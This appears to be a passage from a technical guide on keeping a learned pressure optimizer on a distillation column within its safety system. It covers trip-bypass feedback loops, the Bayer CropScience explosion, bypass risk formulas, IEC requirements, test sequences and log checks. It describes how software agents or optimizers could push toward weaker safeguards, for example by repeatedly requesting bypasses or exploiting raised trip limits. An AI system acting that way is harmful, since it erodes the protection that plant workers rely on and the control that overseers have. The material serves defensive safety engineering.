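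Two of the 2026 designs close this gap by penalizing the correction itself. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* trains its critic on the corrected action and penalizes the policy for proposals the filter has to change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses PPO and adds a loss that pulls each proposal towards its filtered version, because frequent corrections leave a mismatch between the actions PPO learns from and the actions the machine carries out. On the column, such a penalty could be 1,000 euros a year for each 0.1 bar of correction, which is too small to affect the best pressure but enough to make 9.5 bar a better proposal than 10.4 bar.

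In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a simulated car learned to drift. Training with the filter converged faster and earned higher average rewards than training without it. The filter made heavy corrections at first and fewer as the car learned. Some early runs still ended when the car strayed too far from its path, so the filter did not remove the need for a rule that ends runs. The result is only mild evidence for a column that trips less than once a year, because a car can repeat its task many times.

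For the column, the training simulator should contain the same state table that the DCS will use, including its limits and fallback values. The optimizer should train in every state where it keeps some authority, including the bypass state, and with every pressure limit that the state logic may pass to it. Because the policy will have adapted to that table, any later change to the state logic calls for at least repeating the simulated runs before the optimizer returns to service.

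## Why frequent trips lead to bypasses, and how to prevent it

The pressure limit, the state logic and the training objective all assume that the column's safety function stays in service and acts at 10.0 bar. People can bypass the function or raise its trip point, and they have a reason to. Every trip interrupts production and requires a difficult restart, and either change is often quicker than lowering the pressure. If people raise the trip point and the optimizer then runs the column at a higher pressure, the trips return, and people have a reason to weaken the function again.

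### The loop on the column

If the owner sets the pressure limit at 9.6 bar instead of 9.5, the column trips about 6.3 times a year, at a cost of about 1.27 million euros. A pre-alarm at 9.8 bar warns operators before a trip. Ordinary variation sets it off about 6 times a year with the column at 9.4 bar, 195 times at 9.5 and 2,400 times at 9.6. At 9.6 bar, that is more than six alarms a day, and only about one in 375 ends in a trip, so operators will probably start to ignore the pre-alarm.

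An engineer who wants the trips to stop can weaken the function in three ways:

- Raise the trip setting to 10.1 bar. At 9.6 bar the column then has 0.43 demands a year instead of 6.3.
- Add a delay, so that the steam valve closes only after the pressure has been high for a minute. This removes trips from short peaks. In a cooling failure that adds 0.1 bar a minute, the valve closes at 10.1 bar, but in an upset that adds 1 bar a minute it closes at 11.0.
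- Bypass the function, which ends the trips and the protection together.

The higher trip setting reduces trips only until someone raises the optimizer's limit. If the plant defines that limit as 0.4 bar below the trip setting, the limit rises to 9.7 bar, and the column again trips 6.3 times a year. After three rounds, the column runs at 9.9 bar with the trip at 10.3. The vessel and its relief valve have not changed, so the column now runs 0.3 bar closer to real damage and still trips as often as at the start.

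Evidence for the links in this loop is uneven:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| The optimizer narrows the margin | Follows from any objective that improves towards a limit |
| Trips and pre-alarms multiply | Calculated from pressure variation; plants with learned optimizers have not published before-and-after counts |
| Trips cost production | Certain, though the amount differs between plants |
| People weaken the function | Surveys of factory machinery and an investigated explosion; few figures from process plants |
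| The optimizer uses the new room | Inferred; no published case appears to document it |

The last step also depends on people. An optimizer with a fixed pressure limit of 9.5 bar gains nothing from a higher trip setting until somebody raises that limit, or removes it because the column "never trips any more". Retraining can hide the problem, because the data recorded after the change include months of high pressure without a trip.

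### How often people bypass, and why

Process plants rarely publish how often they bypass safety functions. *Inhibits and Overrides*, a thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, searched operator action logs from several installations run by the oil company Statoil for long-lasting overrides, redundant signals overridden at the same time, periods of unusually high activity, and the instruments that appeared most often. An owner can run the same searches on the column's logs. An instrument that keeps appearing probably has a poor transmitter or too small a margin.

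Some bypasses do not appear in logs. *You Have SIS Bypassed Right Now and Don't Know It* (2021), a conference paper, describes many that occur in the field, where the control-room operator cannot see them, often by accident during maintenance. These are unrelated to frequent trips, so a count of bypasses alone does not show that trips are causing them.

Better figures on bypassing exist for factory machinery. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, collected general estimates from about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail for Germany's accident insurers. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), a German newsletter article, the study found that people had bypassed around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, and not only on old machines. The article attributes much of this to machines that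 have no safe way to do set-up, adjustment or troubleshooting.

The insurers' association ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, 839 respondents estimated on average that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The figure for the raw materials and chemical sector was 22.4%. The overall figure is not comparable with the 37% from the first survey, which counted devices rather than machines. Both surveys rest largely on estimates, and DGUV recruited its respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted people already worried about the subject.

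The motives in the DGUV survey fit the loop. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. About 45% said people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, which get in the way of work, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which people generally find less of a hindrance. On the column, a function is a hindrance if it trips six times a year, but not if it trips every two or three years.

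Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Where superiors tolerated this practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and accidents from defeated safeguards were about twice as common (36.8% compared with 17.9%). These are correlations, and companies with badly designed machines may have both more tolerance and more accidents.

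Removing a machine guard mainly endangers the person who removes it, whereas bypassing a trip on the column endangers everyone nearby. Bypassing a trip also usually takes a permit or a password. The German percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often trips are bypassed in process plants, but the motives are probably similar.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. This account follows the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The vessel, called the residue treater, used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide ingredient. The breakdown gives off heat. At about 135 °C methomyl breaks down as fast as it is fed in, but in a cold vessel it accumulates and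 can later react all at once. An interlock, an automatic block in the control system, therefore kept the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot enough.

The heater often could not reach the temperature the interlock required. During start-ups, some operators bypassed the interlocks and opened the feed valve by hand when the vessel was about five degrees short, because the reacting chemicals would supply the remaining heat. CSB chairman John Bresland testified to the US House of Representatives that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew of it. The team that did the 2005 hazard study apparently did not know about the heater problem. It assumed that the interlocks worked in every operating mode, so it did not ask management to fix the start-up problem.

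The August start-up followed a long shutdown in which Bayer had replaced the vessel and the control system. Staff skipped filling the vessel with clean solvent and heating it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left a bypass on a second interlock, which required the liquid to be circulating. The feed contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the usual amount, because of faults upstream. When an operator started the circulation pump at 18:14, the liquid was at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature began to climb 24 minutes later, and the high-pressure alarm sounded at about 22:25. The vessel burst at 22:33, killing two workers who had gone to check the vent.

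People had adopted the bypass to get past a shortfall of about five degrees. That night it let feed into a vessel that was 70 degrees too cold, because a bypass removes protection against large deviations as well as small ones. Similarly, an operator who bypasses the column's trip because of brief peaks at 10.05 bar also removes its protection against a cooling failure.

CSB found that the bypassing led directly to the runaway reaction, but it also blamed poor training on the new control system, faulty equipment and an inadequate review before start-up. Its report is inconsistent about access to the safety interlocks. CSB wrote in one passage that operators did not have the password needed to change them, but in another it blamed the bypass on a lack of password control.

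The Bayer unit had no optimizer, and the trouble came from a weak heater, not a narrow margin. The 2005 team had also noted that the unit had no separate SIS. The case is good evidence that people will routinely bypass a protection that blocks production, and that a hazard study can miss this for years, but it is not evidence for the last link of the loop.

### What a bypass does to the hazard frequency

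Bridges and Massello (2025), in *Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service*, a consultancy's conference paper, give a simple formula for a safety function that is out of service part of the time:

average PFD = b + PFD × (1 − b)

Here b is the fraction of the year in bypass, during which the function fails every demand. At 9.35 bar the column has about 0.28 demands a year. With a PFD of 0.01 and no bypass, the hazard frequency is 0.0028 a year. If the function is in bypass for 2% of the year, about 7 days, the average PFD is 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0298, and the hazard frequency is 0.0083 a year. The time in bypass contributes about twice as much risk as the rest of the year.

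Bridges and Massello use the formula to set the maximum time a protection can be out of service. Ordinary risk analysis works in powers of ten, so they allow the average PFD to rise by a factor of about 3.2, after which it would round up to the next power. The limit is 80 days a year for a PFD of 0.1, 8 days for 0.01 and 19 hours for 0.001. They would normally allow one such bypass a year, and would never allow two protections against the same accident to be bypassed at once. A site that agrees on these limits in advance can avoid a new risk assessment for each bypass.

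The formula assumes that demands are as frequent during the bypass as in the rest of the year, but an optimizer can make that false. The table describes a column that runs at 9.5 bar except during a bypass lasting 2% of the year.

| Pressure during the bypass | Demands a year at that pressure | Hazard frequency for the year |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 0.43 | 0.0043 |
| 9.0 bar | 0.21 | 0.0085 |
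| 9.5 bar | 0.43 | 0.013 |
| 9.6 bar | 6.3 | 0.13 |
| 9.7 bar | 195 | 3.9 |

Running for a week at 9.6 bar without the trip is within the 8-day limit, but it raises the year's risk by a factor of about 30. At 9.7 bar, several unprotected demands are likely in that week.

Bypasses also tend to happen at bad times. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* advises caution in issuing bypass permits when the plant is unstable. At Bayer, operators bypassed the interlocks during start-up, when the vessel most needed them. If demands on the column at 9.35 bar are five times as frequent as usual during a bypass, the year's hazard frequency is 0.031, or 11 times the figure without a bypass. An owner who bypasses the function because it trips too often is, by definition, bypassing it while demands are frequent.

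### What IEC requires during a bypass

Two clauses of IEC 61511-1, which Elliott quotes in full, set the conditions for bypassing a device. Clause 16.2.3 requires the owner to apply compensating measures that keep the process safe during the bypass, and to limit the bypass's duration and the process variables. Operators must have instructions for what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and must know the maximum time allowed. The owner must review this information regularly. Clause 16.2.4 allows the process to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough.

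For the column, an operator could compensate by watching the control system's pressure transmitter and closing the steam valve at 9.8 bar. HSE's usual figure for operator error is one failure in ten demands, so this measure is ten times as likely to fail on demand as the function it replaces. A time limit and a lower pressure reduce the risk further, but the demand rate at 9.0 bar is still half the rate at 9.5 bar. The hazard analysis has to determine whether the combination is enough. Agreed maximum times, as Bridges and Massello propose, could shorten that work but not replace it.

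An optimizer that keeps raising the pressure will exceed the operating limit, even with a valid permit and an operator watching. The permit should state the maximum pressure as a number, and the DCS should prevent the optimizer from exceeding it.

IEC clause 11.7.2.2 also requires a design that minimizes the need to bypass the safety system while hazards are present. A note to the next clause suggests time limits and a cap on the number of simultaneous bypasses. When a bypass reaches its time limit, the DCS should raise an alarm and move the column to its fallback, as in the state table. It should not put the bypassed function back in service automatically, because a disconnected transmitter could then trip the column.

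### Countermeasures and their costs

The most direct countermeasure is the automatic cap in the column's state table, which holds the pressure at 9.0 bar while a bypass is active. This costs about 188 euros an hour, or 31,500 euros for a full week. The lower demand rate reduces expected harm by about 495 euros an hour, using the earlier assumption that an accident costs 20 million euros. The cap also prevents a bypass from increasing production, even though the objective no longer includes the cost of a trip. To prevent the last step of the loop, engineers should write the normal limit as a fixed 9.5 bar and never as a distance from the trip setting.

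The second countermeasure is to charge trip losses to the optimizer's benefit account, the yearly calculation that the owner uses to decide whether the optimizer is profitable. If the account counts only extra feed, running at 9.6 bar instead of 9.2 gains 1.2 million euros a year. If it also counts the additional trips, the optimizer loses about 20,000. However, trips are rare, and some have nothing to do with the optimizer. At 9.5 bar, a trip caused by one failed cooling pump would cancel 22% of a year's 900,000 euro gain. The owner can average over three years and charge only the trips above the 0.24 a year expected at 9.2 bar. This avoids arguments about who caused each trip, but a bad limit may take a year or two to show up in the account.

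A review after each demand is quicker. It should cover the optimizer's setpoints in the hour before the demand and any bypass, delay or new trip setting requested in the month after. At 0.43 demands a year, this takes a few days of engineering time every two or three years. At 6.3 a year, the reviews still cost little compared with the lost production, but people will tend to treat them as routine, which is a reason to lower the limit before that happens.

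Formal change control covers the other two ways of weakening the function. Any change to a trip setting, a delay or the optimizer's limit should require a written reason, a check against the hazard study and approval from someone outside the shift. The Bayer study team had noticed that operators could make unauthorized program changes and alter alarm settings, but recommended no improvement in access control. A request to raise the trip to 10.1 bar may be justified, for instance if the original setting was needlessly low, but the reviewer should consider separately whether the optimizer's limit should change.

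Change control causes delays. At one of Bridges and Massello's client sites, with about 1,000 staff and 10 production plants, change reviews overwhelmed the people competent to do them. AIChE warns that time pressure on those who authorize permits can lead them to assume that it "seems OK to proceed". A plant therefore needs enough reviewers, or few enough requests, for each change to be examined and not just signed off, and reducing trips reduces the number of requests.

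Finally, no software agent should be able to set or request a bypass. The hardwired key switch that Kenexis recommends prevents agents from setting one, as long as staff turn it back after use. Requests need a rule as well, because software can repeat them until a tired operator accepts one. The ban should include agents that draft maintenance permits. An agent that detects a failing transmitter can report the fault, and a person can decide whether the repair needs a bypass. The plant loses some convenience, such as automatic proof tests that set and clear their own bypasses.

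### Whether a cap makes people hide bypasses

A serious objection to the cap is that it discourages technicians from using the official switch. Using the switch triggers the cap and loses the plant 31,500 euros in a week, while a jumper wire in a cabinet doesn't trigger it. The German surveys support this objection, since people defeat safeguards that get in their way, and the cap makes the official switch more of a nuisance.

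The harm depends on how many bypasses people hide and how long those bypasses last. Suppose a hidden bypass leaves the column at 9.5 bar and lasts five times as long as a declared one, because nobody is reminded to remove it. The cap halves the demands during declared bypasses, but if it leads people to hide more than about 11% of bypasses, the column has more unprotected demands than it would without a cap. Nobody has published the percentage that people hide at process plants. The comparison assumes that the 9.5 bar limit holds with or without the cap. If it does not, an uncapped optimizer could go to 9.6 bar or higher during a bypass, and the cap is clearly better.

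A looser pressure cap reduces the incentive to hide bypasses. A cap of 9.2 bar cuts the loss from 188 euros an hour to about 113, but it raises the demand rate from 0.21 to 0.24 a year and gives the operator 8 minutes instead of 10 in a cooling failure. An owner who suspects hidden bypasses should probably accept that tradeoff.

The supervisor also has a reason to prefer the jumper if the shift's production target stays the same during a capped week. The owner can address this by taking capped hours out of the target and counting them against the optimizer. Spare devices remove the problem for the most common work, because a column with three transmitters needs at most the milder limit for degraded voting while a technician repairs one. DGUV's respondents also supported technical remedies: 72.4% chose intelligent safeguards, including controls that detect when someone has defeated them, while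 66.9% chose a clear commitment from management.

Comparing a plant's recorded bypass time with the expected time can reveal some hidden problems. Kenexis' *SIS Bypass Activity Metrics* calculates the expected time from the design assumptions. A plant with 100 safety instruments, each failing once in 20 years and needing 72 hours to repair, should have 5 repairs and 360 hours of bypass a year. Kenexis treats a higher total as a sign of less reliable instruments, slower repairs or illegitimate bypasses. On the same assumptions, the column's single transmitter should be bypassed for 3.6 hours a year, so a bypass lasting 2% of the year is almost 50 times the expected time.

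A low bypass total deserves the same suspicion. If maintenance records show five transmitter repairs on single-transmitter functions and the SIS logged only two bypasses, someone probably did three of the repairs with a jumper, a forced value or a closed hand valve. Managers should ask how those repairs were done and should not punish the technician who answers. If they do, the next repair will be missing from the maintenance records too.

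## How to test the link and keep checking it

The pressure limits, the state table and the cap during a bypass work only if the right signal arrives in time. A trip signal on the column passes through five stages before the optimizer reads it, and a mistake at any of them can stay hidden until the next real trip, which may be two years away. The owner therefore has to trigger trips, bypasses and link failures on purpose, first on a simulator and then on the plant.

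### The test sequence

| Test | Where | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay recorded trips | Simulator | Optimizer loses authority within 10 seconds; the DCS accepts no setpoint from it after that |
| 2. Force each status signal | Simulator for the responses, planned shutdown for the wiring | Every signal, when on, off and marked bad, produces the response in the state table |
| 3. Cut the communication link | Running column | SIS status becomes unknown within 15 seconds; setpoints freeze for 10 minutes, then go to 9.0 bar and at most 19 t/h |
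| 4. Apply and remove a bypass | Running column | Pressure setpoint goes to 9.0 bar; optimizer cannot raise the steam; limits stay until the person who did the work confirms |
| 5. Trip the second column | Planned shutdown of that column | First column stays at or below 60 t/h of feed and a 9.2 bar setpoint until the second completes re-entry |
| 6. Reset after a long outage | End of a planned shutdown | Every setpoint and mode matches the restart procedure; pressure peaks below 9.5 bar |

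Replaying a recorded trip can show whether the optimizer loses authority at the right moment, but it cannot test the restart, because the recorded pressures don't respond to the optimizer's actions. Testing the restart requires a simulator that models the column without steam, connected to copies of the state logic and the optimizer. Engineers should first check that the simulator reproduces a recorded shutdown, say to within 0.2 bar. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, likewise advises checking simulations against real-world results before relying on them.

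Three years of operation at 9.5 bar contain only one or two demands. The team can get more tests from each recording by starting the trip at different points in the optimizer's 5-minute cycle, including a few seconds before a write. The simulator can also combine states. The eight abnormal states in the state table form 28 pairs. Some pairs are impossible, but each of the others should produce the more restrictive of its two states' responses for every setpoint.

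In the second test, the technician should force the status bit in the SIS logic, not the DCS tag. Forcing the DCS tag would test the state logic and the optimizer's input list but not the gateway. Forcing anything in the SIS could accidentally disable the trip, so this step should wait until the column is shut down.

The third test should break the connection between the SIS and the gateway, because the gateway may then keep sending old values. The technician should repeat it with a bypass active, and the display must still show "bypassed". A separate test, cutting the connection between the optimizer and the DCS, checks the other timer. The DCS should take the optimizer off 11 minutes after its last completed calculation, and the steam should reach 15 t/h about 10 minutes later.

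The fifth test has to last at least half an hour, because the feed moves in the earlier example took 20 minutes to trip the running column.

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes adapting established methods such as HAZOP to AI. The paper comes from HSE's science division and is not HSE policy. A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) goes through a design using guide words such as "no", "late", "reverse" and "other than". For the trip bit, "reverse" could mean that 1 stands for "healthy" in the SIS and "tripped" in the DCS. "Other than" could mean that someone has swapped the two columns' tags. A test that checks only whether a trip signal arrives will miss the swap, so the tester should also confirm that the other column's status stays normal.

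### Sharing a shutdown or a proof test

A deliberate trip at full production would cost about 200,000 euros and require a risky restart. Simulation avoids both, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, physical tests cover things that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops. The owner can run a physical test cheaply by using the trip button to begin a planned shutdown, after operators have reduced the feed as far as their procedure allows.

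Proof tests can also check part of the sequence. When a technician feeds a false 10.0 bar signal into the safety transmitter's input with the steam valve bypassed, the SIS sets its trip bit although steam is still flowing and the real pressure is 9.0 bar. The state logic has to recognize this trip signal as false, so the DCS should take the optimizer off and raise an alarm without closing the steam control valve. If the logic is wrong, the test will stop production, so engineers should run the same case on the simulator first.

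HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* warns that some test methods do not reveal every failure, and that some components cannot go through their usual test while the process is running. The column's shut-off valve, for example, cannot be fully closed during operation, so any test that depends on its real closing time should be done during the shutdown.

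Tests 3 and 4 need a running column because the correct response depends on steam flowing. The SIS still protects the column during the link test, which takes about half an hour and is best done at 9.2 bar. Re-entry also has to be tested on the live plant. The operator should request re-entry once too early, to confirm that the DCS rejects the request, and again after 2 hours of steady running, when the optimizer's first write should change nothing.

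### One trip test with numbers

Suppose the column is at 9.2 bar with a steam setpoint of 20 t/h. The operator presses the trip button 3 seconds before the optimizer's next write.

| Seconds after the trip | Event | Steam setpoint (t/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SIS commands the shut-off valve closed and sets the trip bit | 20.0 |
| 2 | Trip bit reaches the DCS | 20.0 |
| 3 | Optimizer writes its next move | 20.3 |
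| 4 | Shut-off valve finishes closing | 20.3 |
| 5 | Steam flow reads near zero, and state logic removes the optimizer's authority | Follows the flow to 0 |

The optimizer loses authority after 5 seconds, during which the setpoint rises by 0.3 t/h. The delay and the rise are both acceptable because the DCS then discards the change. The timing of the button press matters because a trip at a random moment has only a 1 in 60 chance of starting within the 5 seconds before a write, so a casual test would almost never cover this case.

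The team should then repeat the test on the simulator with the trip bit blocked. The DCS can now detect the trip only from the steam flow staying below half its setpoint for 2 minutes, so the optimizer keeps its authority for about 125 seconds. It can make at most one move in that time, which limits the setpoint change. However, the flow controller has fully opened the steam control valve by then, and without the trip bit nothing closes it. The restart checklist should therefore require a closed control valve before any reset, whatever the status signals show.

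In the last test, the optimizer stays on through an 8-hour outage and calculates 96 times. The DCS should accept none of the results, even if the optimizer has wound up to 26 t/h. Before the reset, the tester compares every setpoint, controller mode, valve output and laboratory correction with the restart procedure rather than with the values from before the trip, because the 20 t/h that was right for the running column is too much for a cold one.

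After the reset, the operator brings the steam up to 12 t/h. In the wind-up example, 35 t/h with almost no cooling raised the pressure by 0.4 bar a minute, so 12 t/h should raise it by about 0.14 bar a minute at worst. If the pressure loop needs 2 minutes to open the cooling valve after the pressure passes a setpoint of 9.0 bar, the pressure will peak at about 9.3 bar.

The simulator should also run the restart once with the state logic switched off. The column should then trip again about 6 minutes after the reset, as it did in the wind-up example. If it doesn't, the simulated restart is too gentle to reveal the fault, and passing the test with the logic on is little evidence that the logic works.

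### Matching the logs each month

Signals that worked on the day of the test can fail later, for example after someone renames a tag. A control engineer can check for this once a month by comparing the SIS event log with the logs of the DCS and the optimizer:

1. Check that the three clocks agree to within a second or two.
2. List every trip, reset, bypass, override, force and transmitter fault in the SIS log.
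3. Find the matching change of state in the DCS log, and the matching input in the optimizer's log.
4. Count the events that are missing, and those that arrived late (more than 10 seconds in the DCS, or more than one 5-minute cycle in the optimizer).
5. Look for changes of state with no SIS event behind them, and for setpoints that the DCS accepted while the optimizer had no authority.

Suppose there were two bypasses and one 4-minute spurious trip in March. The DCS recorded all three, but the trip is missing from the optimizer's log. The 10-minute hold on the trip bit has probably failed, and nobody is using the trip count. One missed trip is enough reason to repeat the forcing test for that signal.

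Most months will have little to compare, since at 0.43 demands a year only about one month in 28 has a demand. To supply regular events, the SIS can switch on a spare status bit for 10 minutes once a week, and the engineer can check that it reached the optimizer's log. After ten successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of signals lost is still about 25%. After a year of 52 successes, it is below 6%. The spare bit uses the same route as the trip bit but has its own tag, so this check cannot replace the forcing test.

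The engineer also compares the demand count from the pressure record with the column's budget of 0.5 a year. A single column has too few demands to show quickly whether it exceeds its budget. If a site has 20 such functions, their combined budget is 10 demands a year, and a site averaging 10 would see 16 or more in a year only about 5% of the time. One cooling failure can trip several units together, so the engineer should count such a group as one event in both the budget and the record.

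Every real trip should then go into the replay set. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends feeding incidents back into test scenarios in this way, and for a column that trips so rarely, real trips are the only source of new realistic cases.

### Changes that call for a retest

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model or new optimizer software | All replays and pairs of states; pressure variation during the first month |
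| New safety function | Its row in the signal table, the forcing test, and the parallel trip if units share feed or cooling |
| Changed trip setting | The demand calculation, the replays, and a check that the optimizer's limit has not moved with the setting |
| Update to the gateway, SIS or DCS software | Forcing, link and bypass tests, with timings |
| New optimizer inputs or a different cycle time | Forcing tests and the timed trip |
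| New valve, condenser or restart procedure | The long-outage reset |

Retraining is the easiest change to miss because IEC's life cycle for safety systems covers modifications to the SIS, and retraining the optimizer doesn't modify the SIS. The site's broader rules for managing change still apply. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* includes software, control systems and testing programmes among the changes to manage, and calls for named, competent people to approve them. Under the same guidance, a temporary change must not outlast its approval without a review, so a two-week trial at 9.55 bar should end automatically.

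An optimizer that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to test, so the owner should freeze the model between retests and store its version number with each test record and in the optimizer's log.

### What standards and regulators ask for

BSI, Britain's standards body, still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original TR 5469, as current in August 2026. It is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements. Most of it concerns AI inside safety functions, but its Usage Level C fits the column's optimizer. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, that level is for AI that lies outside the safety function and can affect it indirectly, such as a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system.

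A separate SIS alone doesn't justify claiming Level D, which is for AI that has no effect on the safety function because it is sufficiently separated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. Moving the column from 9.2 to 9.5 bar raises demands from 0.24 to 0.43 a year, so the optimizer belongs in Level C, which assumes the model learns only offline. For the least understood class of AI, which may include deep neural networks, no known set of methods reduces risk enough, according to the report. This strengthens the case for relying on state logic, which engineers can build and review under existing standards.

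The report's advice on testing covers simulation, deliberate fault injection, physical tests and monitoring in service, but it does not mention trip or bypass status. An owner could therefore follow it closely without ever forcing a trip bit.

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, as the successor. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The scope includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, which fits the column well. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Its wording could still change, so a test plan should not depend on it.

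Under British law, HSE already requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and controls that reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It sets goals but prescribes no tests for an optimizer, though it has studied AI in process safety at major-hazard sites and plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, takes a similar general position. Its *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* warns that AI can reduce or increase risk, and that industries with major-accident hazards are particularly vulnerable. For now, the owner has to write and defend the pass criteria.

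### What an assessor should ask

British major-hazard sites already have to show much of the paperwork. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for the safety reports that such sites submit, gives examples that include hazard studies, the safety requirement specification, and reports on testing, commissioning and validation. For the optimizer, an assessor should also ask for:

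- the signal table with real tag names, and the state table with the reason for each number
- the test records, including failed tests, with the model and software versions
- the last twelve monthly log comparisons
- the demand count beside the figure in the risk analysis
- the list of tags that the optimizer's account can write to

| Question | Worrying answer | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| What did the optimizer do in the last real trip? | "The operator switched it off." | Nobody knows what it wrote before then |
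| Where did you force the trip signal? | "On the DCS screen." | No one has tested the gateway |
| What does the DCS show when the link fails? | "The last good value." | A trip after the failure would look like normal operation |
| Can the optimizer's account write to a bypass switch? | "It has never done that." | The account may have permission |
| Has the optimizer changed the number of demands? | "No, the safety system is separate." | The owner has not compared demands with the risk analysis |
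| Which model version did you test? | "The supplier keeps it up to date." | The version in service may be untested |
| Which tests failed the first time? | "None of them." | The tests may be too easy to detect a fault |

The last answer can be honest, especially on a second unit that copies the first. The assessor can check by asking to see the simulated restart with the state logic switched off. If there is more time, the assessor should pick one trip or bypass from the SIS log, without telling the staff in advance which one, and ask them to trace it through the DCS log, the optimizer's log and the shift notes.
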